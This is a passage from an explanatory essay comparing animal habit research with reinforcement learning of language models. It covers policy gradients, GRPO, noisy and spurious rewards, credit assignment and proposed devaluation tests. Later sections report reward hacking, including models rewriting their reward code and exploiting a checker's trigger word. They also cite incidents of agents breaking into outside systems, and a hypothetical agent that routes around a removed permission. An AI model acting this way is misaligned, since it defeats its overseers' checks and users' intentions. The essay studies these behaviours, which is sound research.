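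A lever press therefore corresponds to an action, a pellet to a reward, and the chamber to the situation. The pellet and the reward correspond least closely, because a pellet is a particular food that a rat may stop wanting, whereas a machine's reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the policy.

### The policy-gradient update

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. Let θ stand for the policy's adjustable numbers, π(a) for the probability of action a, and R(a) for the average return after that action. For a single choice,

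average return = Σ π(a)R(a)

The algorithm changes θ in the direction that raises this average fastest. With ∇ for the rate of change as θ changes, that direction is

Σ R(a)∇π(a) = Σ π(a)R(a)∇log π(a)

The right-hand side is an average over the actions that the agent actually takes, so the algorithm can estimate it from experience without a model of the environment. After an action with return R, it applies

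change in θ = ηR∇log π(a)

where η is the step size. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, give the version for language models, in which the action is a whole written response.

Suppose an agent can only press or wait, and an S-shaped curve converts θ into π, the probability of pressing. Then ∇log π(a) is 1 − π after a press and −π after a wait. If a reward of 1 follows a press with probability p₁ and a wait with probability p₀, the average change is

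η[π(1 − π)p₁ − (1 − π)πp₀] = ηπ(1 − π)(p₁ − p₀)

The last term is the contingency. When reward is equally likely whatever the agent does, p₁ equals p₀, so both actions have an advantage of zero and the average update is zero.

An agent that presses 95% of the time when free rewards begin will, on average, keep doing so, because pressing and waiting have the same return. Hammond's rats pressed less. The agent would too if each press carried a small penalty, since waiting would then have the higher return.

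### Baselines and free reward

Most policy-gradient methods subtract a baseline from the return before each update. A baseline b that does not depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to 1:

Σ π(a)b∇log π(a) = b∇Σ π(a) = 0

The usual baseline is the average return in the situation. Subtracting it from the return gives an estimate of the advantage and makes the updates less noisy. Suppose an agent presses a quarter of the time and receives a reward of 1 after every action. Without a baseline, each press raises θ by 0.75η and each wait lowers it by 0.25η, and these changes cancel only over many actions. With a baseline of 1, every update is zero.

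Context competition, in which free food is credited to the chamber, is supposed to have an effect in animals similar to that of a baseline. The analogy is between equations, and it is inexact. If presses earn a reward 5% of the time, waits earn nothing and the agent presses in a quarter of all seconds, the context's strength in the Rescorla-Wagner model settles at 0, while the baseline settles at 0.0125 because it includes earned rewards. Competition also changes how strong the action becomes, whereas a baseline does not change the average update. Without a baseline, the update looks more like free food strengthening whatever else the rat was doing.

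Current language-model training often uses a group average as the baseline. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers problems whose answers a program can check. An algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to the same problem and gives each one the advantage

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

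If one of four responses is correct and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers, that groups with identical rewards are common even when the checker is right, and that one variant of GRPO discards them.

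### Four reward structures

Rewards in machine reinforcement learning fall into four rough classes, and a single task can belong to more than one. The comparisons with animal experiments are analogies.

| Reward structure | Animal arrangement | Example | Effect of acting more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per success | Ratio schedule | A point for every target hit | Income rises in proportion |
| Replenishing, capped or rate-limited | Interval schedule | A resource that regrows after collection | Income rises less and less |
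| At the end of an episode | Delayed outcome | One verdict on a long search | Depends on the whole sequence |
| Partly independent of the action | Free outcomes | A checker that accepts some wrong answers | Only the difference between actions matters |

A small example shows how the first two differ. At each step, an agent either works or rests. Under the ratio-like rule, each step of work has a 20% chance of earning a reward. Under the interval-like rule, if no reward is available, one has a 20% chance of becoming available at each step, and it stays available until the agent works. The agent has no memory, so it works with the same probability π at every step. Its income per step is 0.2π under the first rule and 0.2π/(0.2 + 0.8π) under the second. The last two columns of the table give the average return from working minus the average return from resting, including later rewards.

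| Chance of working | Income, ratio-like | Income, interval-like | Work minus rest, ratio-like | Work minus rest, interval-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

When the agent works half the time under the interval-like rule, each step of work has a 33% chance of an immediate reward. But working raises the expected return by only 0.11 compared with resting, because it often collects a reward that a later step would have collected anyway. This difference equals the slope of the feedback function, so a policy-gradient agent that counts later rewards responds to the slope, while one that counts only immediate rewards responds to the chance of reward per action.

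If each step of work subtracts 0.1 from the reward, working all the time is best under the ratio-like rule. Under the interval-like rule, an agent that counts later rewards settles at working about 54% of the time and gets a net reward of 0.12 per step. An agent that counts only immediate rewards works at every step, because each step has a 20% chance of success even when it works constantly, and it gets a net reward of 0.10 per step.

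### A fixed interval for learning agents

An agent with memory could do better on an interval schedule by waiting until a reward is likely. *Chronocooked*, a benchmark by Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues (2026), tests whether agents learn to time an interval when nothing in their surroundings shows how much time has passed.

The agent moves around a small grid, puts an onion in an oven and waits for soup. A hidden timer runs for a fixed number of steps, from 4 to 24 in different versions. Trying to take the soup early has no effect, and the agent earns a reward of 1 only when it delivers the soup. The researchers recorded when the agent began the unbroken run of attempts that ended with it getting the soup. They compared a network without memory to two types of recurrent network, which carry information from one step to the next.

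All the designs learned to deliver soup in at least one run. The network without memory began responding almost as soon as the oven was on. The larger recurrent networks waited before responding, and waited longer when the interval was longer. None reproduced the full pattern of human and animal timing, in which the average response time and its spread both grow in proportion to the interval.

Pednekar and colleagues acknowledge that early attempts carry no penalty, so trying constantly is as good a policy as waiting. Since the reward did not favour waiting, the recurrent agents' preference for it must have come from something else in their design or training. In an extension of the task, the agent could take the soup at any time but earned less for taking it early or late, so this version did reward accurate timing.

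The benchmark only partly resembles a fixed-interval schedule. Each episode ends after one reward, so an agent cannot learn how its response rate affects how often it receives rewards. The experiment provides evidence about timing, but not about whether interval-like rewards affect behavioural control in machines as interval schedules do in rats.

### One graded attempt per task

When a language model is trained on mathematics problems, the training program sets how many responses the model writes, and a checker grades each one once. Unlike a rat with a lever, the model can't earn more reward by responding more often, and no reward builds up while it is idle.

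The closest animal arrangement to machine reinforcement learning is a ratio schedule run in separate trials, such as Vandaele and colleagues' signalled trials of five presses each. In machine reinforcement learning, each attempt also succeeds or fails on its own merits, but the number of attempts is fixed. Since the response rate never varies, a correlation between response rate and reward rate has no clear counterpart. The kind of response does vary, so the relevant contingency is the difference in reward between better and worse answers to the same problem.

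GRPO can also sample 16 responses to one problem from the same version of the model and compare their rewards. A rat cannot make this kind of comparison, because when it presses a lever, it never finds out what would have happened if it had waited at that moment instead.

### Loosening the tie on purpose

Researchers have weakened the link between correct answers and reward deliberately, by adding errors to the checker. Gupta and Joshi summarise the effect of random errors with a quantity called J:

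J = P(reward given correct) − P(reward given incorrect)

J is the rate at which a checker accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. It has the same form as the action-outcome contingency, with a correct answer in place of a press. If a checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, J is 0.7. The 20% is in effect free reward, and subtracting the group's average reward from each answer's reward removes it.

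According to the survey, an analysis by Rad and others predicts that a model learns at a speed proportional to J when J is positive, drifts when J is zero, and collapses when J is negative. Experiments on code generation agreed with this, but the type of error also mattered. With J at 0.3, models scored 16.0 when most errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong ones, compared with 20.8 without errors.

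A model can learn even when reward depends only weakly on its answers. When Lv and others reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which lowers J to 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on the MATH-500 mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. It learned nothing when they reversed 50%, which lowers J to zero. Other models were less robust. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed, although J was still 0.4.

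Rats usually press a lever less when reward depends less on pressing. For a policy-gradient agent whose actions carry no penalty, a weaker but still positive contingency mainly slows learning of the same policy. Final accuracy can also fall, however, because training time is limited and many methods penalise a model for moving far from its starting point.

Errors that a model can learn to trigger are more damaging, because they create a new contingency between the trigger and the reward. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and others in which the checker accepted any response containing the word "python". Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

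Another kind of error rewards mistakes the model already tends to make. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes training in which all the labels were the model's own wrong answers. Average reward was 149% higher than with correct labels because the model easily produced the rewarded answers, but its responses became less varied and less accurate.

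### Random rewards in language-model training

Random reward is the closest machine counterpart to free food. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with GRPO and five different rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned a reward | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | +29.1 |
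| The model's most common answer in 64 earlier attempts | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of 50% | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

Random reward produced nearly three-quarters of the gain that rewarding correct answers did. It also improved performance when the probability of reward was 70%, 30% or 0.1%, though at different speeds. A reward probability of zero produced no change because every response had an advantage of zero. Llama and OLMo models, which come from other developers, mostly gained little from random or incorrect rewards, and some got worse.

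When most responses are correct, random reward falls mostly on correct ones, but this cannot explain the gain. Most unrewarded responses are also correct, and subtracting the group average makes the two effects cancel. Shao and colleagues looked instead at what the model did before training. It wrote Python code in 65% of its responses, although it could not run the code, and 60.9% of those responses were correct. Without code, its accuracy was much lower, given as 35.0% in the paper's main table and 28.0% in its introduction. After training with random reward, up to 95.6% of responses contained code.

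Researchers tested the link between writing code and accuracy by making models begin each response with a promise to use Python. Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy to 64.4% but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. These results suggest that strengthening a model's habit of writing code would help only if the model already does it well.

Shao and colleagues proposed that random reward could strengthen behaviour through clipping, a safeguard that limits how far each update can move the policy. With the usual limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 0.80 can rise to 0.96, but a word with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024. This uneven limit could favour what the model already tended to write, even though the average advantage is zero. When they switched clipping off, random reward no longer gave a reliable improvement. The revised abstract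 of February 2026 presents this bias as the explanation, whereas the original left the exact mechanism to future work.

### Disputes over the random-reward result

Some critics doubt that the models improved much. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the accuracy scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised evaluations and found discrepancies. If an evaluation understates a model's starting ability, the model can seem to gain ability in training when it only learns the expected format. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain disappeared when they measured the untrained model without its chat template, the standard text placed around each question.

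They also found signs that the test was in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer test, both rates were zero. Wu and colleagues then trained the model on freshly generated arithmetic. Correct rewards gave steady gains, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and reversed rewards quickly made the model worse. They concluded that spurious rewards help the model retrieve memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also found this memorisation in Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same family, but not in Llama or OLMo.

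Chen and colleagues dispute both the clipping explanation and the idea that only contaminated Qwen models benefit. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of the word choices in their runs, and accuracy often rose without it. They calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. This ratio is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ordinary part averages zero under random reward, while a small bias in one direction could accumulate. The runs without clipping are stronger evidence, though Shao and colleagues had already found that such runs vary greatly with the random seed.

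Chen and colleagues propose that random reward does less damage to stronger models. If n of G responses are correct, the average loss of useful signal, compared with a perfect checker, is

n(G − n)/G

With 16 responses, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when either 14 or only 2 are correct, so this formula alone does not favour strong models. They add that a strong model's losses come more from correct answers that go unrewarded than from wrong answers that earn a reward. Even so, a smaller loss does not explain a gain.

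Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the effect of the model from the effect of the responses it learns from. They took two versions of an OLMo model, one from the end of its initial training on general text and one from slightly later, after it had begun training on a more selective mixture of data. Both versions learned from the same stored responses with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination of model and responses. With responses from the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. The quality of the responses cannot account for that difference, and memorised answers are unlikely to explain it because the problems were synthetic.

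In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens (fragments of text). When the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. They conclude that random updates can make an ability more usable if the model already has it and the prompt brings it out.

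The best runs overstate the typical effect, and even the averages are hard to interpret. A model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain far more, so undirected changes could raise the average across runs. But this would not explain why the earlier version gained so little from the same rewards.

These results fit the policy-gradient calculation, which shows only that the first update is zero on average. Individual updates still change the policy, and their effect depends on what the model could already do. Researchers still dispute why some models improve consistently. The resemblance to free food strengthening a rat's existing activities is an analogy that none of these experiments tests.

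### Delayed reward and credit

Many language-model agents now take dozens of actions, such as searches or file edits, before a checker gives one reward at the end. This delay does not harm their learning the way it harms a rat's, because the algorithm keeps a complete record of the episode and, without discounting, a reward counts the same however late it comes. However, it is hard to tell which actions earned the reward.

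Standard GRPO gives every word in a response the same advantage, so a successful search strengthens its useless steps as much as its useful ones. Over many episodes, the credit for useless steps tends to average out, but this takes a lot of data. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) cites evidence from Tan and others that such methods assign the wrong credit to individual steps when rewards are rare.

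A model that guesses the right option in a four-option question gets the same reward as one that works it out. If reasoning succeeds 75% of the time and guessing 25%, the contingency between reasoning and reward is only 0.50. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) finds that part of the group-relative advantage encourages such guessing, both on questions with few possible answers and in search agents that receive a single reward at the end.

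One remedy is to reward progress along the way. *TRACE* (2026) supplements the final reward with feedback on each turn, and describes earlier work that defined a step's reward as the change in the probability of eventual success. Suppose this probability starts at 0.2 and is 0.2, 0.6, 0.5 and 1 after each of four steps. The steps earn 0, 0.4, −0.1 and 0.5, which add up to the overall increase of 0.8.

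The value of an early action is hard to estimate because it may depend entirely on what follows. In a task in *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026), an agent has to find a living thing and then move it to an orange box in the kitchen. Finding it is worth little unless the agent completes the move.

Counterfactual methods ask whether the reward would have come without the action. Meulemans and others put this question in the title of a 2023 paper that *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) cites, "Would I have gotten that reward?" *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, describes three versions for language models that appeared in March 2026. HCAPO has a language model review a finished episode and judge each step in hindsight. CCPO treats each turn like a treatment in a causal model and estimates its effect. C3 replaces one turn with a default and subtracts the estimated result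 from the actual one:

credit for a turn = actual return − estimated return with the default in its place

This comparison is close to action-outcome contingency, with the default action standing in for not acting. The survey warns that knowing the outcome does not separate luck from a causal contribution, and that C3's result depends on the choice of default. Suppose a search agent succeeds and earns 1. If its estimated chance of success is 0.4 when an empty turn replaces its third search, that search gets a credit of 0.6. If the default is instead a generic search with an estimated chance of 0.9, the credit is only 0.1. An experimenter who degrades a contingency faces the same difficulty when deciding what counts as not pressing. The estimates also come from a model, so the survey recommends checking them by returning to the same point in the task and trying the alternative.

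## Whether loosely tied rewards would produce habit-like AI

The animal experiments suggest a hopeful argument about AI:

1. When reward depends only loosely on what an animal does, the animal acts less for the outcome and more from habit.
2. A loose link between action and reward has the same effect on trained neural networks.
3. Developers train AI systems with rewards that depend only loosely on what the systems do.
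4. Trained AI systems will therefore be bundles of habits and not pursuers of goals.

Some people worry that an AI system with an unwanted goal would find a new way to pursue it whenever they blocked the old one. The conclusion that loosely tied rewards produce habit-like AI would reassure them, because a system with only habits would not look for another way.

### Kinds of looseness in animal training

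The link between action and reward can be loose in several ways, which affect animals differently. On a random-ratio 20 schedule, 95% of a rat's lever presses go unrewarded, yet rats trained this way usually remain sensitive to devaluation. Interval schedules and a 20-second delay before the reward have both made rats insensitive to devaluation. But in Garr and colleagues' experiments, rats were as goal-directed when the correlation between pressing and food was weak as when it was strong. Delay and free food may also weaken a rat's knowledge of the outcome without strengthening any habit.

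In tasks with separate, signalled trials, a looser link between action and reward can keep behaviour goal-directed. Thrailkill and colleagues' rats formed habits when every tone brought food and stayed goal-directed when only half of the tones did. Language models also train on separate problems with a clear beginning and end, so if this result carries over, unreliable rewards would keep them goal-directed. The claim that loosely tied rewards produce habits in animals is best supported for interval schedules, where responding faster earns little extra reward, and even there researchers disagree about the cause.

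### What training builds inside a network

Most explanations of the schedule effect assume two processes that compete or add together, and evidence from striatal damage supports this division in rats. An ordinary neural network has no such division before training. Training adjusts its weights to increase reward, which may produce fixed responses, a planner or a mixture of the two.

The term "model-free" can be misleading here. It means that the learning algorithm has no explicit model of the environment, but this does not limit what the network can learn to compute.

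Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for planning inside a network trained without a model of its environment. The network played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The researchers counted the agent as planning only if it formed sequences of future actions, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on the result.

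The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's internal activity where the agent would later move and push boxes. These probes did much better than probes given only the board. The predicted pushes formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, its plans improved, although nothing on the board had changed.

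A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the plans directly. They built levels with a short and a long route, then changed the network's activity to represent the short route as unused. The agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer they changed, compared with about 30% after random changes of similar size. Similar changes to the planned route of a box worked in 56% to 81% of attempts, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes.

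In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a Sokoban network that also learned without a model. Some of its channels store future moves. The connections between these channels encode how each action changes position, which amounts to part of a learned model of the game. The network extends plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals. When a path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so another path can take over.

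Model-free training therefore does not guarantee habit-like behaviour. The Sokoban results don't show how often it produces planning, because the game rewards looking ahead. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

Even an AI that plans could fail a devaluation test. If the programmers decided after training that a box on a target was now worth nothing, the finished Sokoban network would go on planning routes to the targets, as long as its weights were fixed and the board was unchanged, because it does not receive the reward as an input. A rat, by contrast, experiences the change in value before its test, when it eats the pellets and falls ill. A machine can therefore be flexible about how it reaches a goal without being sensitive to the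 goal's value.

Designers can build two systems into a network, as Moskovitz and colleagues did with their control and default networks. In a task with two successive choices, the control network behaved like a model-based learner and the default network like a model-free one, but only under some settings of the penalties. Many other settings produced a mixture. Some language-model training also penalises departures from a starting model. But that model need not be simpler than the trained one, so the penalty gives little reason to expect a separate habit system.

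In *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote habits into a language-model agent by hand. They collected 571 everyday human habits, each with a cue that triggers it, and added a separate controller to retrieve them. They did this because most existing human-like agents are driven by goals, plans or desires. But they skipped modelling how habits form, so their work is not evidence that training could never produce habits.

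The idea that habits save effort also applies poorly to AI. A network that does the same amount of computation at every step saves no time by responding habitually. The idea applies better to a language model that can reason at length before answering, because a habitual answer could save some of that reasoning.

### Contingency in a language model

*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) directly tested whether contingency has a lasting effect on a language model. The main subject was Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that played a text game by answering A or B twice. In the better-controlled of two experiments, 16 pairs of identical copies trained on the same answers in the same order. Each training round had eight plays, two of them answered "B, then A", and gave each copy two rewards.

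One copy was always rewarded for the two plays with the answer "B, then A", while the other was rewarded for two plays chosen without regard to the answers. The contingency between that answer and reward is the probability of reward with the answer minus the probability without it. It was therefore 1 − 0 = 1 for the first copy and, on average, 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the second.

Both copies then learned a new task with different answers and a different format. In all 16 pairs, the copy whose rewards had depended on its answers learned faster, gaining 8.7 percentage points more on average. In the other experiment, copies whose rewards had not depended on their answers learned about as fast as copies with no reward training, so the difference seems to come more from contingent rewards helping later learning than from non-contingent rewards harming it.

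Contingency can therefore have a lasting effect on a network, but Schulz measured how quickly the copies learned something new, not whether their behaviour depended on the value of an outcome. The models were small and could already give the rewarded answer before the experiment. The advantage might also come from any training that consistently moves the weights in one direction, even if the rewards don't depend on the answers.

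Schulz suggests that unreliable graders could slow a model's later learning. If so, correcting a loosely rewarded model would take more training, which would make the hopeful argument less reassuring.

### How loose AI training is

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) attributes recent gains in reasoning mainly to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a reward for a correct final answer. Developers have a practical reason to prefer verifiable rewards, because an algorithm learns nothing useful from a reward that does not separate good answers from bad ones. This training most resembles a ratio schedule run in separate trials.

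A model trained on varied tasks also has to respond differently to each, which resembles the two-action training that often keeps rats goal-directed. But the rats in those experiments usually earned a different food for each action, while a language model gets the same kind of reward, a number, for every task. The model may be closer to Holland's rats, which formed habits when both of their responses earned the same food. Vandaele and colleagues' rats also became insensitive to devaluation in signalled trials, although every five presses reliably earned sugar. The animal evidence could therefore also support predicting habits when rewards are tightly tied to actions.

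Some AI training uses rewards that are only loosely tied to what the model does. Schulz gives three examples: a judge model that scores the same answer differently on different occasions, a test that fails for reasons unrelated to the answer, and a user rating that reflects the user's mood. Rewards at the end of a long task are loose in another way, because they don't show which steps helped.

Even a reliable check can leave part of a response unconstrained. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* argues that a reward for the final answer puts no pressure on the wording of the reasoning before it, so that wording can drift away from ordinary language. None of these cases reproduces the flat feedback function of an interval schedule, where responding faster earns little extra reward. The premise that AI training ties rewards loosely to actions therefore holds for noise, delay and unchecked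 reasoning, but much less well for the looseness of interval schedules, which has the best evidence in animals.

### Responses that outlast their purpose

The best support for the hopeful argument would be a trained response that continues after it stops serving any purpose. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied a similar case, in which a familiar action stops working. They trained small language models from scratch on nine million text games. In one type of game, a key normally opens a chest four times out of five, but in a few games the lock has changed and only a hammer works. When the key fails, the cause could be bad luck or a changed lock.

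The models first learned to imitate a player who weighed this evidence correctly. If the lock changes in 5% of games, the chance that it has changed after k failures of the key is

P(changed) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ)

This gives 21% after one failure and 57% after two. Switching to the hammer is better once the chance passes about 44%, so the best policy is to try the key twice before switching. Before reward training, the models chose the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% of the time after two. After reward training, the figures were 10% and 77%. Rewarding outcomes had made the models choose the better option more consistently in both cases.

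Models that had rarely seen anyone switch in time, however, did not learn to switch. This was true of all 90 training runs in which the original games contained a switch after two failures in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer. Reward training instead cut the small probability that the models had given to the hammer by a quarter to a half. The algorithm could not reward an action that the models almost never tried, but it kept rewarding the key, which usually worked.

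This is good evidence that reward training can entrench a familiar action. But the same rule connected actions to rewards in both the flexible and the inflexible models, which differed in how often the better action appeared and succeeded during training. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs did learn the rare switch.

Reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers did not intend, may also provide evidence of persistence. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Carson Denison and others trained models on a series of tasks where reward was available without doing the task. In rare cases, the models later rewrote a mock-up of the code that calculated their reward. A single stimulus-response habit does not easily explain this, because the exploit took a new form. The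 models may have learned a general tendency to exploit tests or been pursuing reward itself.

The same ambiguity arises when a model keeps exploiting a loophole in a test after a user has told it to stop. It may be repeating a practised response, or it may be pursuing a high score instead of what the user wants. One way to tell these apart is to close the loophole so that the old trick no longer raises the score. A habit should continue for a while, whereas a system that pursues the score should give up the trick and look for another.

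In 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which agents went beyond the limits of their tests and broke into outside systems. This behaviour looks more like persisting towards an outcome than repeating a fixed response.

### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

AI researchers usually measure goal-directedness by how well an agent's behaviour serves a goal. But an agent may fail because it lacks the ability to succeed, so a 2025 measure by Tom Everitt and others takes into account what the agent is able to do. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on this measure, language models' goal-directedness differed from their performance and was consistent across tasks.

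Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, on text maps of small mazes. The model moved one square at a time towards a goal. It made more mistakes in larger and more cluttered mazes, but rotating or mirroring a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. A memorised series of moves would have failed after such changes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

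With the door removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, one with a useless key, it collected the key in 67% of runs. It also reached the goal slightly less often than in matching mazes without a key (71.4% versus 75.5%).

These detours look habit-like, since the key attracts the model even when it opens nothing. However, the prompt explained what the key and door symbols meant, which may have suggested that the key mattered. The researchers also did not control the model's earlier training, so they could not trace the attraction to past rewards.

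The model's internal activity contained a rough map of the maze, including the positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves broadly agreed with that map. This is some evidence that the model had the kind of belief goal-directed action requires, but little evidence that it had the required desire, because the goal never lost its value. A well-trained habit that always led to the goal could score as highly on such tests as an action chosen for its outcome.

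### A devaluation experiment for networks

Schulz and Scheuber propose a devaluation test for a language-model agent, which they say has not yet been run. Experimenters would train one copy of the agent briefly and an identical copy at length, then devalue the outcome and test both copies without feedback. To test the hopeful argument, experimenters would need to vary the reward schedule instead of the length of training.

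1. Start with identical copies of an agent that can work or rest at each step. Work sometimes produces a copper token. In separate sessions, silver tokens arrive whatever the agent does. Each token adds 1 to the reward, and each step of work subtracts a little.
2. Fix the actions in advance, as Schulz did, so that every copy works on the same 60% of steps. The interval-like copies earn tokens by the replenishing rule in the earlier work-or-rest example, with the same 20% chance per step. For the ratio-like copies, each step of work has a fixed 29% chance of producing a token.
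3. Stop training. Tell half of the copies on each schedule that copper tokens are now worthless, and tell the other half the same about silver tokens.
4. Let the agents choose freely between work and rest, with no tokens and no further changes to their weights.

The 29% in step 2 is the chance of success under the interval-like rule when the agent works on 60% of steps (0.2/0.68). Both groups therefore earn about 0.18 tokens per step from the same actions. The 1983 yoking experiment could not achieve this match. But an extra step of work adds 0.29 tokens under the ratio-like rule and only 0.09 under the interval-like one. As in the earlier example, this difference matters only if the training algorithm counts later rewards.

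The small charge for work gives a goal-directed agent a reason to stop once the tokens are worthless.

Before interpreting the test, the experimenters should check that each agent refuses the worthless token and can identify which token its work produces. The table compares agents for which copper is worthless with those for which silver is worthless.

| Schedules on which devaluing copper reduces work | Agents know what work produces | Most likely interpretation |
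|---|---|---|
| Ratio-like only | Yes, on both schedules | The schedule affects control, as the hopeful argument requires |
| Ratio-like only | Only on the ratio-like schedule | Interval-like reward weakened knowledge of the outcome |
| Both | Yes, on both schedules | Loose reward does not produce habits in this agent |
| Neither | Yes, on both schedules | The response persists whatever the schedule |

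Agents that follow a fixed script may learn differently from agents that choose their own actions. Schulz describes a study by Georg Ostrovski and others in which one agent learned a task from its own experience, but another agent trained on that same experience failed to learn it. A second version should therefore let the agents choose during training and use yoking to match their rewards.

An agent could also pass the test without working through a model step by step. *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that tests that change only the reward cannot rule out a successor representation, a stored summary of which future states usually follow. An agent with such a summary could store that each step of work brings 0.29 copper tokens and multiply this by the value of copper. If copper's value drops from 1 to 0, the value of work drops to 0 at once. Experimenters could detect this shortcut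 by making work open a box that contains the token, then letting the agent discover in a separate phase that the box is now empty. An agent that uses its model step by step should stop working, while one that relies on the old summary should continue.

Language models are also harder to test because their training text includes descriptions of habits, and they may behave as textbooks describe. Schulz and Scheuber recommend comparing the trained model with a "told copy", which is given a description of the training instead of undergoing it. If the two behave alike, the description alone is enough to produce the result. They also suggest asking other language models to predict the outcome beforehand. They audited 43 studies that described machines in psychiatric terms or induced comparable states in them, and found that none had run either check.

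The first version of the experiment could avoid this problem by using agents never trained on text. These agents could not understand an announcement, so they would need a separate phase, with no opportunity to work, to learn that a token was worthless. That phase would change their weights, which would make the comparison between copper and silver even more important.

### Harm from habits

A habit-like system could still do harm. Suppose a software agent has learned to delete old log files after every update, and its user now needs those files for an investigation. When the user explains this, the agent should stop if it was deleting the files to do what the user wants, but it may carry on if it was deleting them out of habit.

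The habit would be safer in one way. If the user removed the agent's permission to delete files, a habitual agent would probably fail, whereas an agent that still had the goal of deleting them might look for another way. But training need not produce either pure case. An agent could plan as flexibly as the Sokoban networks and still fail to register that its target had lost its value. It would then keep pursuing the target after the user changed their mind, and find a way around the missing permission.
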